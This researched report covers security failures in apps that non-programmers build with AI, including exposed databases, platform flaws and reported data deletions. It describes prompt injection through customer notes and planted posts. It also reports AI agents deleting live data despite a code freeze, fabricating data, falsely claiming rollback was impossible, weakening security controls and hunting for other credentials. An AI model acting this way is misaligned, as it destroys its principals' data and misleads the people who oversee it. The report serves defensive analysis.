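# Security and safety failures in AI applications built by non-programmers

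## How people who do not program build apps with AI

Vibe coding is the practice of building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without close review. Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025 to describe how he worked on weekend projects. He had stopped reading the AI's changes, and he pasted any error messages back in, which usually fixed the errors. The practice soon spread to people who cannot read code. Someone who runs a hair salon can now type a description of a booking app and have a working version at a public web address the same day. The salon owner is a maker, meaning someone who has an AI build an app and does not read or write its code.

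Some of these apps have left customers' records open to strangers. Some AI agents have deleted data without being asked, or followed instructions that an outsider had inserted into their input. Makers will have trouble noticing the danger in advance, because an app with flawed access rules can look and work just like one with sound rules. Prevention therefore has to come mostly from guardrails rather than the maker. A guardrail is any default, check, block or instruction meant to stop a failure before it reaches users, and it can be built into the platform, the model or the tooling around the model.

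*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) distinguishes vibe coding from ordinary AI-assisted programming. In AI-assisted programming, a developer still designs the software and reviews what the AI contributes. In vibe coding, the AI also makes the design decisions, including where the app should stop trusting what visitors send it. Research on code suggestions for professionals mostly does not cover those decisions.

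### Three kinds of tool

Lovable, Base44, Replit and Bolt are hosted platforms, which turn a user's description into a running app. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) reports that Replit both generates the code and supplies the cloud infrastructure that runs it. Because one company both generates and runs the apps, it can change a default for everyone who builds on its platform at once.

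Makers can instead run a coding agent on their own computers. A coding agent is an AI program that can write code, run commands, change files and access databases. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is the usual example. The maker has to arrange a database and hosting separately, and often lets the agent do this using the maker's own logins. No single company oversees the result, and unless something restricts the agent, it can access much of what the maker can access from that computer.

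No-code builders of chat agents, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, produce an assistant instead of a conventional app. The maker writes in plain language what the assistant should do, connects it to sources such as a mailbox or a customer list, and publishes it to a website or a workplace chat. There may be no generated code to audit. Security depends on which data the assistant can reach and whose messages it reads.

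### How many apps, and whose

Lovable, a Swedish company, publishes the most figures. According to *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, November 2025), Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, counted nearly eight million users and 100,000 new products a day. Deng and colleagues cite over eight million users and more than 100,000 new apps a day as of early 2026. The pace has since risen to 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, according to *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company. Verna also reports more than a billion visits a month to apps built with Lovable. By August 2026 Lovable had counted more than 60 million projects since its launch in November 2024.

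The other platforms publish less. *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports that Replit has 50 million users, including students, teachers and engineers. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) mentions hundreds of millions of projects on the platform, but Replit dates from 2016, so people presumably wrote many of those by hand. Base44 had served over two million users by November 2025, according to its owner, Wix (2025).

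Of the 9,041 AI-built applications that Deng and colleagues collected, 1,007, or about 11%, had a working public address. If the same share of Lovable's 1.2 million weekly projects went live, that would be roughly 130,000 apps a week. But the 11% comes from code that people had put on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and the share may well be higher on a platform with a publish button.

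Many of these apps are built for business use. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) lists customer databases, inventory systems, HR platforms and online shops among the things people make, and about eight in ten people in its user survey hoped to earn money from what they had built. Business apps like these hold information about people other than their makers.

It is much harder to say how many of the builders cannot program. Lovable says 80% of them are in "self-identified non-technical roles", but job titles don't show whether someone can program, since a founder or designer may have written software for years and someone with a technical title may never have built a web app. In Sacra's *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*, the executive recalls that Bolt had expected marketers and technical writers to adopt it, but much of its early adoption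 came from experienced developers who wanted to speed up their work on the visible parts of websites.

Most studies identify the tool that built an app but not whether its maker could program, which is the main limit of the evidence on this subject. Deng and colleagues identified the tool more strictly than most. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave, such as a settings folder or an author tag in the page, and found 74,800 repositories (a project's stored code with its history). They dropped those that were very small, very large or barely documented, and kept a repository only if an AI had made the first saved change, at least 90% of all the changes, and at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 repositories.

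The filter shows that an AI wrote the code, but not whether anyone competent read it. An expert who studies every line and asks the agent for corrections leaves the same traces as a maker who studies none. For example, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had an AI write most of a visualisation tool for a hobby project, in a programming language he knew only a little. Those traces would not distinguish his project from a salon owner's. The GitHub sample probably overrepresents people at ease with programmers' tools, if it is skewed at all. Flaws might then be more common in makers' apps than in the sample, but the repositories alone cannot show that.

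### From a sentence to a live address

Suppose the salon owner opens a hosted platform and types "build me a booking app". The process usually follows the steps below, though details vary between products. At nearly every step, a person or the software makes a security decision.

The request first passes through the platform's harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, standing instructions and checks. The platform decides what those instructions contain. If they include a line about access rules, the salon's app may start out safer without the owner ever learning that the line exists.

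The platform often chooses the model too. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Replit made a mode running on a cheap OpenAI model the default for its paying Core and Pro subscribers. Replit's agent temporarily switches to a stronger model for tasks it rates as needing one. Makers who keep the default therefore do not choose which model writes their app's access rules.

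The model then writes the browser code, which draws the calendar and the booking form. (Deng and colleagues found that 96% of their applications were web apps, mostly in JavaScript and related languages.) This code is sent to every visitor's device, where the visitor can read and change it. If the app only hides the "all bookings" page from ordinary customers, they may still be able to get the data behind it. The model usually determines whether a check runs in the browser, where a visitor can bypass it, or on the server, where it can refuse a request.

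Server code runs on machines that visitors do not control, and the salon's app might use it to charge a deposit or send a confirmation. Each such function needs its own check on who is calling it, and again the model may or may not write one. People can mistake a platform's built-in protections for this check. Supabase, which hosts the databases behind many AI-built apps, warns in its *API keys* documentation that one of its platform checks does not by itself authenticate a caller who sends only an application's key, so the function's own code has to do that.

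The database stores names, phone numbers and appointment times. In a common design, the browser code queries it directly, with no server code in between, so only the database's own rules limit a visitor's access to the records. The database company sets the starting permissions, the model writes the rules, and the platform may or may not check them.

The app needs keys to connect these parts. Keys are long strings of characters that identify one piece of software to another. The model places each key in the code, but the maker can also mishandle one, for instance by pasting a payment service's key into the chat and asking the AI to "make it work".

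The last step is hosting, when the maker presses a button and the app gets a web address. The maker decides whether to publish the app and, where the platform offers the choice, who can access it. The platform decides which checks run before publication. According to Çıtak, in November 2025 Lovable ran checks before deployment but left makers of sensitive apps to hire their own security experts. Platforms have kept changing their defaults since then.

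An app built with a coding agent on the owner's computer has the same parts, but the owner makes more of the decisions and has to pick a database service and a host and hand over the logins. It is also unrealistic to expect the owner to catch mistakes by looking at the code. The median application in Deng and colleagues' collection had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and the median time between an application's first and last saved changes was about eight days.

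### Keys, logins and permissions

Two kinds of key matter most, and confusing them causes trouble both for makers and for readers of security news. A public key may sit in the browser and grants only what the database rules allow. A secret key bypasses those rules and must stay on the server. Supabase compares the public key to one taped to a building's front door, which opens only the lobby, and the secret key to the master key. (Its own term for the public key is "publishable"; older apps call the pair "anon" and "service_role".)

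A public key is supposed to be in an app's browser code, so finding one there reveals no flaw. Whether it poses a risk depends on what the project's access rules let its holder do. A secret key in the same place is an emergency, because anyone who copies it can reach all of the project's data. Supabase rejects its newer secret keys when a request comes from a browser, which should make some misplaced keys fail early and visibly. The company notes that a leaked key still works from other tools.

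Both keys identify only the application calling the database, so the app needs a login to identify the user. Establishing who a user is is called authentication, and deciding what that user may see or do is called authorisation. Apps can authenticate users correctly and still fail at authorisation, which a maker may never consider because the login screen is reassuring.

### Three bookings, two users

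Databases of this kind usually handle authorisation with row-level security, a set of rules that set who may read or change each record. For example, a table might hold three bookings, with user A owning bookings 1 and 2 and user B owning booking 3. A stranger is anyone who sends the database a request with the public key and without logging in.

"No rule" turns out to be ambiguous, as Supabase's *Row Level Security* makes clear. Row-level security may be off for the table. Or it may be on while nobody has written a rule yet, in which case the database returns nothing to anyone who uses the public key. The two have opposite results:

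| State of the table | Stranger can read | User A can read | User B can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, row-level security off | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| No rule, row-level security on | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Rule: any logged-in user | nothing | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Rule: owner only | nothing | 1, 2 | 3 |

The table covers the case where the database's coarser permissions, which Supabase calls grants, allow reading. The database checks grants before any rule. In many existing Supabase projects, every new table starts with full grants to read, change and delete records, for both strangers and logged-in users. With those grants in place and row-level security off, a stranger could also cancel all three appointments.

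The "owner only" rule works like a filter that the database adds to every query. When user A asks for all bookings, the database returns only those whose owner field matches the identity in A's login. Someone who has not logged in has no such identity, so no booking matches and the database returns nothing.

Giving access to "any logged-in user" often provides almost no protection, though it looks like a reasonable compromise. If the salon lets anyone register with an email address, as a booking app more or less must, a stranger can create an account and log in within a minute. Supabase also offers anonymous sign-ins for visitors who do not want to register, and those visitors count as logged in too. The rule suits an internal tool where the company issues every account, but it is the wrong rule for customers' phone numbers, even when authentication works correctly.

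The salon owner's "my bookings" page probably requests only the current user's bookings, so in testing it looks correct under "owner only", under "any logged-in user", and with row-level security off. Testing with a second account would not help, because that account's page would also look right. Only the setup in the second row looks broken, because every page is empty, but it is also the only one in which nobody's data is at risk. If the owner complains that the bookings have vanished, the AI may loosen the rules until they return. Deng and colleagues found real apps in which an agent had cleared an error by weakening a security control.

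In a booking app, an "owner only" rule prevents user B from seeing that user A has taken Tuesday at ten, so the calendar offers the slot twice. A sensible fix is a view (a saved query that presents part of a table) that shows only the booked times. But in Supabase, views ignore row-level security by default. If the model builds the view from whole records instead of times alone, it can expose both customers' names and phone numbers even though the rule on the underlying table is correct. Recent versions of the database have a setting that makes a view obey the underlying table's rules, but someone has to know to turn it on.

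Supabase asks developers to write separate rules for reading, adding, changing and deleting data, then test each table as both a logged-out visitor and a logged-in user, checking what should work and what should fail. This is good advice for people who can write database code, but a maker who can't write it can only ask the AI to follow the advice, and must first have heard of it.

None of the rules applies to the secret key, so a request that includes it can read all three bookings in every row of the table.

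### When the app contains an agent

Prompt injection occurs when an AI treats text in its input as an instruction, even though the text came from someone with no right to instruct it. Suppose the salon adds an assistant that goes through the day's bookings and answers customers. A customer can type an instruction to the assistant into the notes field of a booking. The model receives both the owner's instructions and the customer's note as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which has the authority to instruct it. Authentication does not help, because the customer is a legitimate user filling in a field meant for customers.

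How much harm an agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning the data it can read and the actions it can take without asking. A planted instruction can do little through an assistant that sees one booking at a time and drafts replies for the owner to send. If the same assistant has the secret key and can send email by itself, a planted instruction could get it to email out the whole customer list, even with the "owner only" rule in place. The coding agent that built the app also has permissions, which sometimes let it alter or delete the live database, so it can cause damage without any outsider being involved.

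### Exposure and breach

Data is exposed when strangers could read it, and breached when there is evidence that someone took or altered it. News coverage often calls both a "leak", but they require different proof. A researcher can prove an exposure from outside by showing that the database answers a request it should refuse. Proving a breach requires further evidence, such as access logs, altered records, or the data turning up for sale. If row-level security was off on the salon's table for a month, the three bookings were exposed for that month, but only good logs could show whether anyone copied them. A maker who has never heard of access logs is unlikely to have kept them, so "no evidence of a breach" at a small app may only mean that there were no logs to check.

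## Reported cases of apps and platforms that exposed data

A flaw in a single app puts its users at risk, and its maker can in principle fix it, but a flaw in a platform may put every app on it at risk, and the makers of those apps can only wait for the company to act. Security researchers and journalists have documented cases of both since early 2025.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, modelled on the discussion site Reddit. People register their agents, which then post, comment and vote. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a developer told an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, to build the site, and that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents less than a week later. The founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" and had only had a vision for the technical architecture. This is a clear case of vibe coding, but the founder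 may know how to program, since Krebs on Security calls him a developer, and he could perhaps have read the code.

The fullest account is Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz, a cloud security company, examined Moltbook on 31 January 2026 by browsing it as any visitor could. Within minutes, its researchers had access to the whole live database, which held about 4.75 million records. These included access tokens for 1.5 million agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 people. A token works like a password, so a stranger could have taken over any account on the site. The researchers also found 4,060 private conversations between agents and about 35,000 email addresses, most of them from people who had signed up for early access to another Moltbook product. Some of the conversations contained OpenAI keys, which put accounts at that company at risk too.

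The data was exposed because the Supabase project lacked row-level security, a basic safeguard. The public key was in the browser code, as intended, but without row-level security anyone with the key could read everything. Letting browsers query a database directly leaves little room for error. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told Semafor that developers can get this design right but that the odds "are extremely low".

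Fortune (2026) reported that strangers could also write to Moltbook's database. Wiz confirmed this by changing a live post. Agents on Moltbook read one another's posts and may act on them, so anyone who edited a popular post could have planted instructions for thousands of agents at once.

Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC. By 23:29 the team had secured the tables with the agents' tokens and their owners' details, and by 00:13 it had secured the private messages. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts, which the team stopped at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found more open tables, including the one with most of the email addresses, and the team finished the last fix at 01:00. Wiz traces the incident to a single configuration setting, but row-level security is set separately for each table, and the repair took four rounds. Wiz pointed out what the team had missed, and a maker working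 without that help might have stopped after the first round.

Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so others may have found it too, but Wiz presents no evidence that anyone took data. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* therefore goes further than Wiz's findings when it says that Moltbook "was breached" within three days of its launch.

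### A grading app with its check reversed

In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, described 16 flaws in an education app built with Lovable, and rated six of them critical. Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The Next Web puts the exposure at 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, some from the University of California's Berkeley and Davis campuses, and adds that some users were probably minors. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, strangers could also delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk emails and get at grade submissions. (Despite the headline, the article describes faulty access controls and no malware.)

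The AI wrote this app's access check backwards. According to Khan, the code blocked people who had logged in and let everyone else through. This flaw is harder to catch automatically than Moltbook's, because a tool that only looks for an access check would find one. To find the flaw, someone would have to send a request without logging in and see whether the app refused it.

Khan reported the flaws through Lovable's support channel, and according to The Next Web, the company closed the ticket without responding. A Lovable spokesperson later said that every project gets a free security scan before publication and that the developer decides whether to act on the results. It is unclear from this statement whether the scan had flagged this app. Neither article reports whether the maker could program, whether anyone fixed the flaws, or whether anyone besides Khan gained access.

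Lovable has taken the same position on responsibility in disputing a flaw listed in a Spanish government catalogue. According to the entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. But Semafor reported that in April 2025 the company had told users that a website built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". Lovable also suggested a human security review for sensitive data, but its assurance gave users little reason to pay for one.

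### Enrichlead

Indie Hackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, describes Enrichlead's maker, whom it calls Leo, as a non-programmer who built his product without understanding how it worked and so did not know where it was vulnerable. Leo had used Cursor, an AI code editor, and had said so on X.

In March 2025 Leo posted that he was under attack. Strangers had used up the allowance on his API keys, bypassed the subscription and put junk in his database. He said he was not technical and was taking longer than usual to work out what had happened. The keys were for outside services that charge by use, so anyone who copied one could spend his money. People could also use the product without paying, which suggests that the payment check ran in the browser or was missing.

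Leo learned of the flaws in Enrichlead because people were already exploiting them, not because a researcher had warned him privately. This makes it one of the few cases with known misuse. eChai Ventures' *AI coding*, a reading list for founders, calls his thread "the canonical cautionary tale", but the evidence is thin. It consists mostly of Leo's own posts, which list symptoms and include no logs or code.

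Based on this case, Indie Hackers advises makers to keep their API keys private. This is right for the keys Leo lost. Taken literally, it would not have helped Moltbook, because its tables would have been just as open with the public key hidden.

### Tea and the problem of attribution

The founder's or maker's own words, or Lovable's showcase, link the three cases above to AI-written code. No such link has emerged for the best-known leak blamed on vibe coding, which was at Tea, an American app where women share warnings about men they have dated. In July 2025, strangers found about 72,000 of Tea's images in unprotected storage, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to verify their accounts. People copied the images and circulated them online, so this was a breach as well as an exposure.

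It is very unlikely that someone built Tea by describing it to a hosted platform, although many commenters called it a product of vibe coding. The company said that the exposed images came from an old storage system and belonged to users who had joined before February 2024, a year before Karpathy coined the term and nine months before Lovable launched. Programmers were already using AI assistants by then, so AI may have written some of the code.

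The argument from dates applies only to the images. A few days later, 404 Media reported a second exposure at Tea, of more than a million private messages, some of them recent. Nobody has shown whether a person or an AI wrote that part of the system. Programmers left storage open to strangers long before they had AI tools, and an exposed app looks much the same from outside whoever wrote it.

### Base44

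Wiz reported a flaw in Base44 in July 2025, soon after Wix had bought the platform. Base44 offered app makers three access settings. The default let anyone sign up and log in. The second had "private" in its name but also let anyone sign up. Only the third limited an app to invited users, who had to log in through their company's own system.

Even under the third setting, the strictest that Base44 offered, the platform's sign-up service would register a stranger for a company's app. The service relied on an identifier that was not secret, and it did not check whether the app was accepting new users. Once registered, the stranger could log in like an employee. Wiz confirmed the bypass on several companies' apps, including internal chatbots, knowledge bases and human resources tools.

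Internal tools like these can safely let every logged-in user read the records only if the company controls who gets an account, and Base44's flaw removed that control. No rule or test a maker could reasonably have thought of would have revealed the flaw, and using a better model to write the app would not have helped.

The repair was much simpler than at Moltbook and required nothing from makers. Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July, verified the fix on 10 July, and published its account on 29 July. A shared platform creates a single point of failure, as Wiz argues, but it also let one company fix the flaw in every app within a day.

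Base44 said that it had "so far" found no evidence that an attacker had used the flaw against any customer, and that it was still investigating. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it is better evidence than the same claim from an individual app maker, because a platform can search its records across all of its apps. Wiz still suggested that customers check their apps' analytics for unfamiliar registrations from 9 July or earlier.

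### Lovable's public projects

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher wrote on X that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' projects. Dharampal-Hornby (2026) reported in *Lovable denies mass data breach* that the researcher claimed to have downloaded the source code of one user's website and read a project's full chat history, which contained names, email addresses and dates of birth. Screenshots appeared to confirm these claims.

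The chats were arguably more sensitive than the code. Makers use them to explain how their business works and to paste in error logs. They also share credentials there, as the researcher noted in posts quoted by The Stack. The Next Web adds that the source code contained database credentials, and that one affected project's exposed data included real people's names, job titles and payment-customer numbers. "Credentials" could mean secret or public Supabase keys. Secret keys would have let anyone who read the code reach the data. If the keys were public, any visitor to the app could already have found them, and the records were open because the project's own access rules were weak.

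Lovable gave three different explanations of the incident within a week. It first said that it "did not suffer a data breach", that its documentation of the word "public" had been unclear, and that showing the code of public projects was intentional. Later that day it apologised for that statement and said that the code and chats of public projects had originally been visible to everyone, as on GitHub, but many users had thought "public" meant only that people could visit their finished app. Lovable said it had gradually tightened the settings and blocked access to chats on public projects, but had accidentally restored that access in February 2026 while reorganising permissions in its own systems.

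In the same statement, Lovable said that researchers had reported the problem through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other companies. It said HackerOne's staff had closed the reports because they thought the behaviour was intended. Later that week Osika, Lovable's chief executive, withdrew the suggestion that HackerOne was at fault. He wrote that Lovable's own disclosure process "was broken" and that the team had learned of the incident from X. The team then deployed a fix within hours.

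The 48-day exposure cited in press reports is the time from the first report to HackerOne on 3 March to the public posts of 20 April, during which nobody acted on the report. According to eChai Ventures' summary of Lovable's fuller account, code and chats were readable for eleven weeks in total, which would put the start in early February.

It is less clear whether Lovable had protected newer projects but not older ones. According to The Stack, the researcher requested two projects by the same developer. Lovable's servers refused to return one created in April 2026, but returned the full source code of an older one that the developer had edited ten days earlier. The researcher concluded that Lovable had added ownership checks only for new projects. But Lovable had made new projects private by default in December 2025, so the newer project may have been private and the older one public. Lovable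 did not address the comparison in either of its two statements. Under both explanations, people who had started building earlier had weaker protection unless they or the company changed it.

Lovable says the incident affected only public projects, so makers had slightly more control here than at Base44. But until May 2025 only paying customers could make a project private. Makers on the free plan could have avoided the problem only by keeping secrets out of the code and the chat, or by later changing a setting that many users had misunderstood. Lovable did not say in either statement that it had checked its logs for other people who had read projects during those weeks, so it denied a breach without giving the evidence that would support the denial.

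### Orchids and Adalo

The demonstration against Orchids in early 2026 put at risk the computer of the person building the app. Orchids builds apps and games from text prompts and claims around a million users. Hill, in *Vibe Coding Platform Security Flaw Allows Zero-Click Hack*, describes a controlled test in which a security researcher secretly added malicious code to a BBC reporter's project and then took control of the reporter's laptop, without the reporter having to click on anything. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, gives a similar account, in which the reporter was using the platform to make a game and the researcher could read and edit its code.

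The reporter had agreed to be the target, so the test proves that the flaw could be exploited but doesn't show whether criminals had exploited it. The test also shows a risk that a review of finished apps would miss. Someone who had only built a harmless game, with no customers or database, could still have lost control of a laptop holding tax returns and saved passwords.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has described problems in another app builder, Adalo, that affect every app made with either version of the platform. An attacker with a single token from one visitor's session could collect an app's entire user database. As at Base44, the fault is in the part that all the apps share, so individual makers cannot repair it.

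### How cases become public

Case reports are good evidence of how these failures happen. At Moltbook, for example, missing access rules left tables open. Access stopped as the team secured each table, which supports this diagnosis. The evidence of harm is weaker. Outsiders are known to have taken or misused something only at Enrichlead and Tea. In the other cases, the only people known to have gained access are the researchers who reported the flaws.

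A handful of cases also cannot show how often AI-built apps fail. With so many apps in use, the same few news stories could have appeared whether one app in three was exposed or one in ten thousand. Three incidents cannot establish The Next Web's claim that Lovable is "representatively insecure", so the article relies on scans and code studies to support it.

Researchers also choose which apps and platforms to examine. Wiz examined Moltbook while it was attracting attention across the industry, and chose Base44 partly because companies were trusting it with sensitive data. Khan picked an app from Lovable's own showcase, and Leo had advertised how he built Enrichlead before the attacks began. A salon's booking app with forty customers would probably never be reported, even if its records were open. Researchers also mostly find flaws they can see from outside with a browser and perhaps a free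 account. An internal tool that lets an employee read a colleague's salary is less likely to become a published case.

Wiz sells security products, and both of its accounts end with an invitation to book a demonstration. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the findings, since Wix and the Moltbook team both acted on them within hours. But a security company has far more to gain from publishing a serious flaw in a famous product than a review that found nothing wrong.

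How companies respond also affects which cases get reported. Khan's ticket had been closed before his findings reached the press, and the Lovable researcher went public after waiting 48 days. If Lovable had fixed either problem promptly, it might not have made the news. Reported cases therefore probably make platforms look slower to respond than they usually are, although Wiz published the Base44 and Moltbook cases even after quick repairs.

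## Reported cases of agents that deleted data

AI agents have also deleted data when no outsider was involved. In the best-known cases, an investor, a photographer and a software company founder each gave an agent an ordinary task, and the agent deleted something they had not asked it to delete.

### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app by chatting with Replit's agent. The app was for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who start software businesses. After about a week he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with made-up data and reports. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent then deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told it to change nothing without his permission.

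SaaStr says it lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune (2025) gives matching round numbers. The Register also mentions 4,000 records, but those were of fictional people in a database the agent had made up. Lemkin said he had given the agent an instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says the instruction was to freeze the code, but The Register quotes his remark right after describing the fictional people, so it may have been about made-up data.

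After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covered database changes.

Lemkin called the agent's statements lies. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports a more mundane explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation. That could account for the false claim about rollback, but not for the made-up data. The agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This is poor evidence either way, because a language model asked why it did something will write a plausible reason whether or not it is true.

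The app used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit then released the separate databases in beta.

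Fortune's article calls Lemkin a software engineer, which is probably wrong. TechTarget calls him a venture capital investor, and another SaaStr post describes building more than ten working apps "without writing a line of traditional code". So he was building apps as a non-programmer, though he knew what a code freeze was and thought to try a rollback.

### Google Antigravity

Google launched Antigravity, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, on 18 November 2025, and pitched it to hobbyists as well as professional developers. Nine days later it erased the D: drive of a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M. He told The Register that he knew some web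 code but was not a developer. He wanted a program that would sort his photographs into folders by the ratings he gave them.

The agent was trying to clear the project's temporary files, but its command targeted the whole drive instead of the project folder. The command also bypassed the Recycle Bin, so Tassos could not recover the files, though he had copies of most of them on another drive. He had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He accepted part of the blame and blamed Google for the rest, because it had built a tool that could issue such a command with no safeguard to stop it. Google said it was investigating.

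The evidence is his own account and a video of the agent's messages. Eight months later, in July 2026, another user reported the same kind of failure in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum. The user wrote that Antigravity had wiped a whole C: drive during work on scripts and maps. This report is unconfirmed.

### PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to run their bookings and payments. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a login mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway,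 the company that hosts PocketOS, using a token it had searched for and found in an unrelated file. A single request erased the live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the missing data from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and Tom's Hardware reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane said that Railway had recovered everything.

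Crane does not say whether he writes code, but his company's business is building software, and it has customers who have been with it for five years. The company had a separate staging environment and written project rules, and it paid for one of the best models on sale. None of this prevented the deletion, because the team did not know that a token it had created for managing web domains could also delete databases.

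### Access the agents did not need

Each of these agents used access that someone had left available to it, so it didn't have to bypass any protection. In every case, the task required much less access than the agent had.

| Case | What the agent could do | What the task needed | A limit that would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change and delete live records | Change code and test records | A separate test database, with no power to change the live one |
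| Antigravity | Run commands on any drive without asking | Change files in the project folder | Confinement to that folder |
| PocketOS | Use a token with full control of a Railway account | Change the staging environment | A token that could only manage domains |

Restricting the agent to the project folder would have somewhat inconvenienced Tassos, because a program for sorting photographs eventually needs access to them. He could have tested it on copies of a few dozen photographs in that folder.

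Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works, for example to one project or environment, rather than what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, a token for managing them would still have needed access to the live environment, where it could presumably have deleted the database. Tokens limited by type of operation, which Crane demands, are therefore the better remedy.

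Professionals give agents this kind of access too. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team whose machines held credentials for live databases. All three had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. The developers had meant to discard these scratch tables, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as incidents. But the team had no independent check to stop the agents from deleting a table that mattered.

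### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the model's input, alongside the task, the code and any error messages. The model usually follows such instructions, but nothing in the database enforced the freeze, so it carried out any command that came with a valid login. A limit enforced outside the model does not depend on the model following instructions. If the salon owner's agent has a login without permission to delete bookings, the database rejects any attempt to delete them.

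*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it acknowledged the instruction and then ignored it, which better models may do less often. In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the model's context. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, which may leave out the user's instructions. The maker also has the most work to lose in a long session. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a safety director at Meta had told an OpenClaw agent to wait for her approval before acting, and she blamed such an omission for the loss of emails from her inbox.

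Enforcement can also fail if it is in the wrong place. In 77 of the reports, a harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could get around the restrictions by running an ordinary system command. Filters for dangerous commands have a similar weakness, since there are many ways to delete a file. Zhong and colleagues therefore want the file system to enforce the limits, because every command has to go through it.

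Agents also tend to look for a way around an obstacle. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to try other paths after a user refuses permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent at the company that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent did much the same when its staging login failed. The failure would have been harmless if another file had not contained a more powerful token. Restricting an agent's own login does little good if the agent can read someone else's, which matters most for makers who run an agent on their own computer.

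### Separate test and live databases

According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the live database. The agent works on a development database and, in most apps, can read live records through a read-only copy. This restriction would have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's data, and it requires no knowledge from the maker. However, it does not keep live records private from the agent.

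Changes the agent makes to the structure of tables in the test database still reach the live one when the maker publishes an update on Replit. If the agent has renamed a column, the maker has to confirm that it is a rename, or the live data in that column is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for approval. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the maker, who may not understand databases well enough to judge the change.

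The rule also covers only the live database that Replit manages. If makers connect an outside database and give the agent a login with full powers over it, the agent can still delete live data, as it did in Lemkin's case. Other users have looked for ways to undo the separation between the test and live databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user found having two databases "a little annoying" during fast development. Another suggested pointing the live app at the test database, which would recreate the arrangement in which the agent deleted Lemkin's records.

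PocketOS had separate environments for testing and live use, but the same token worked in both. Separate environments protect live data only if each has its own credentials.

### Approval before irreversible actions

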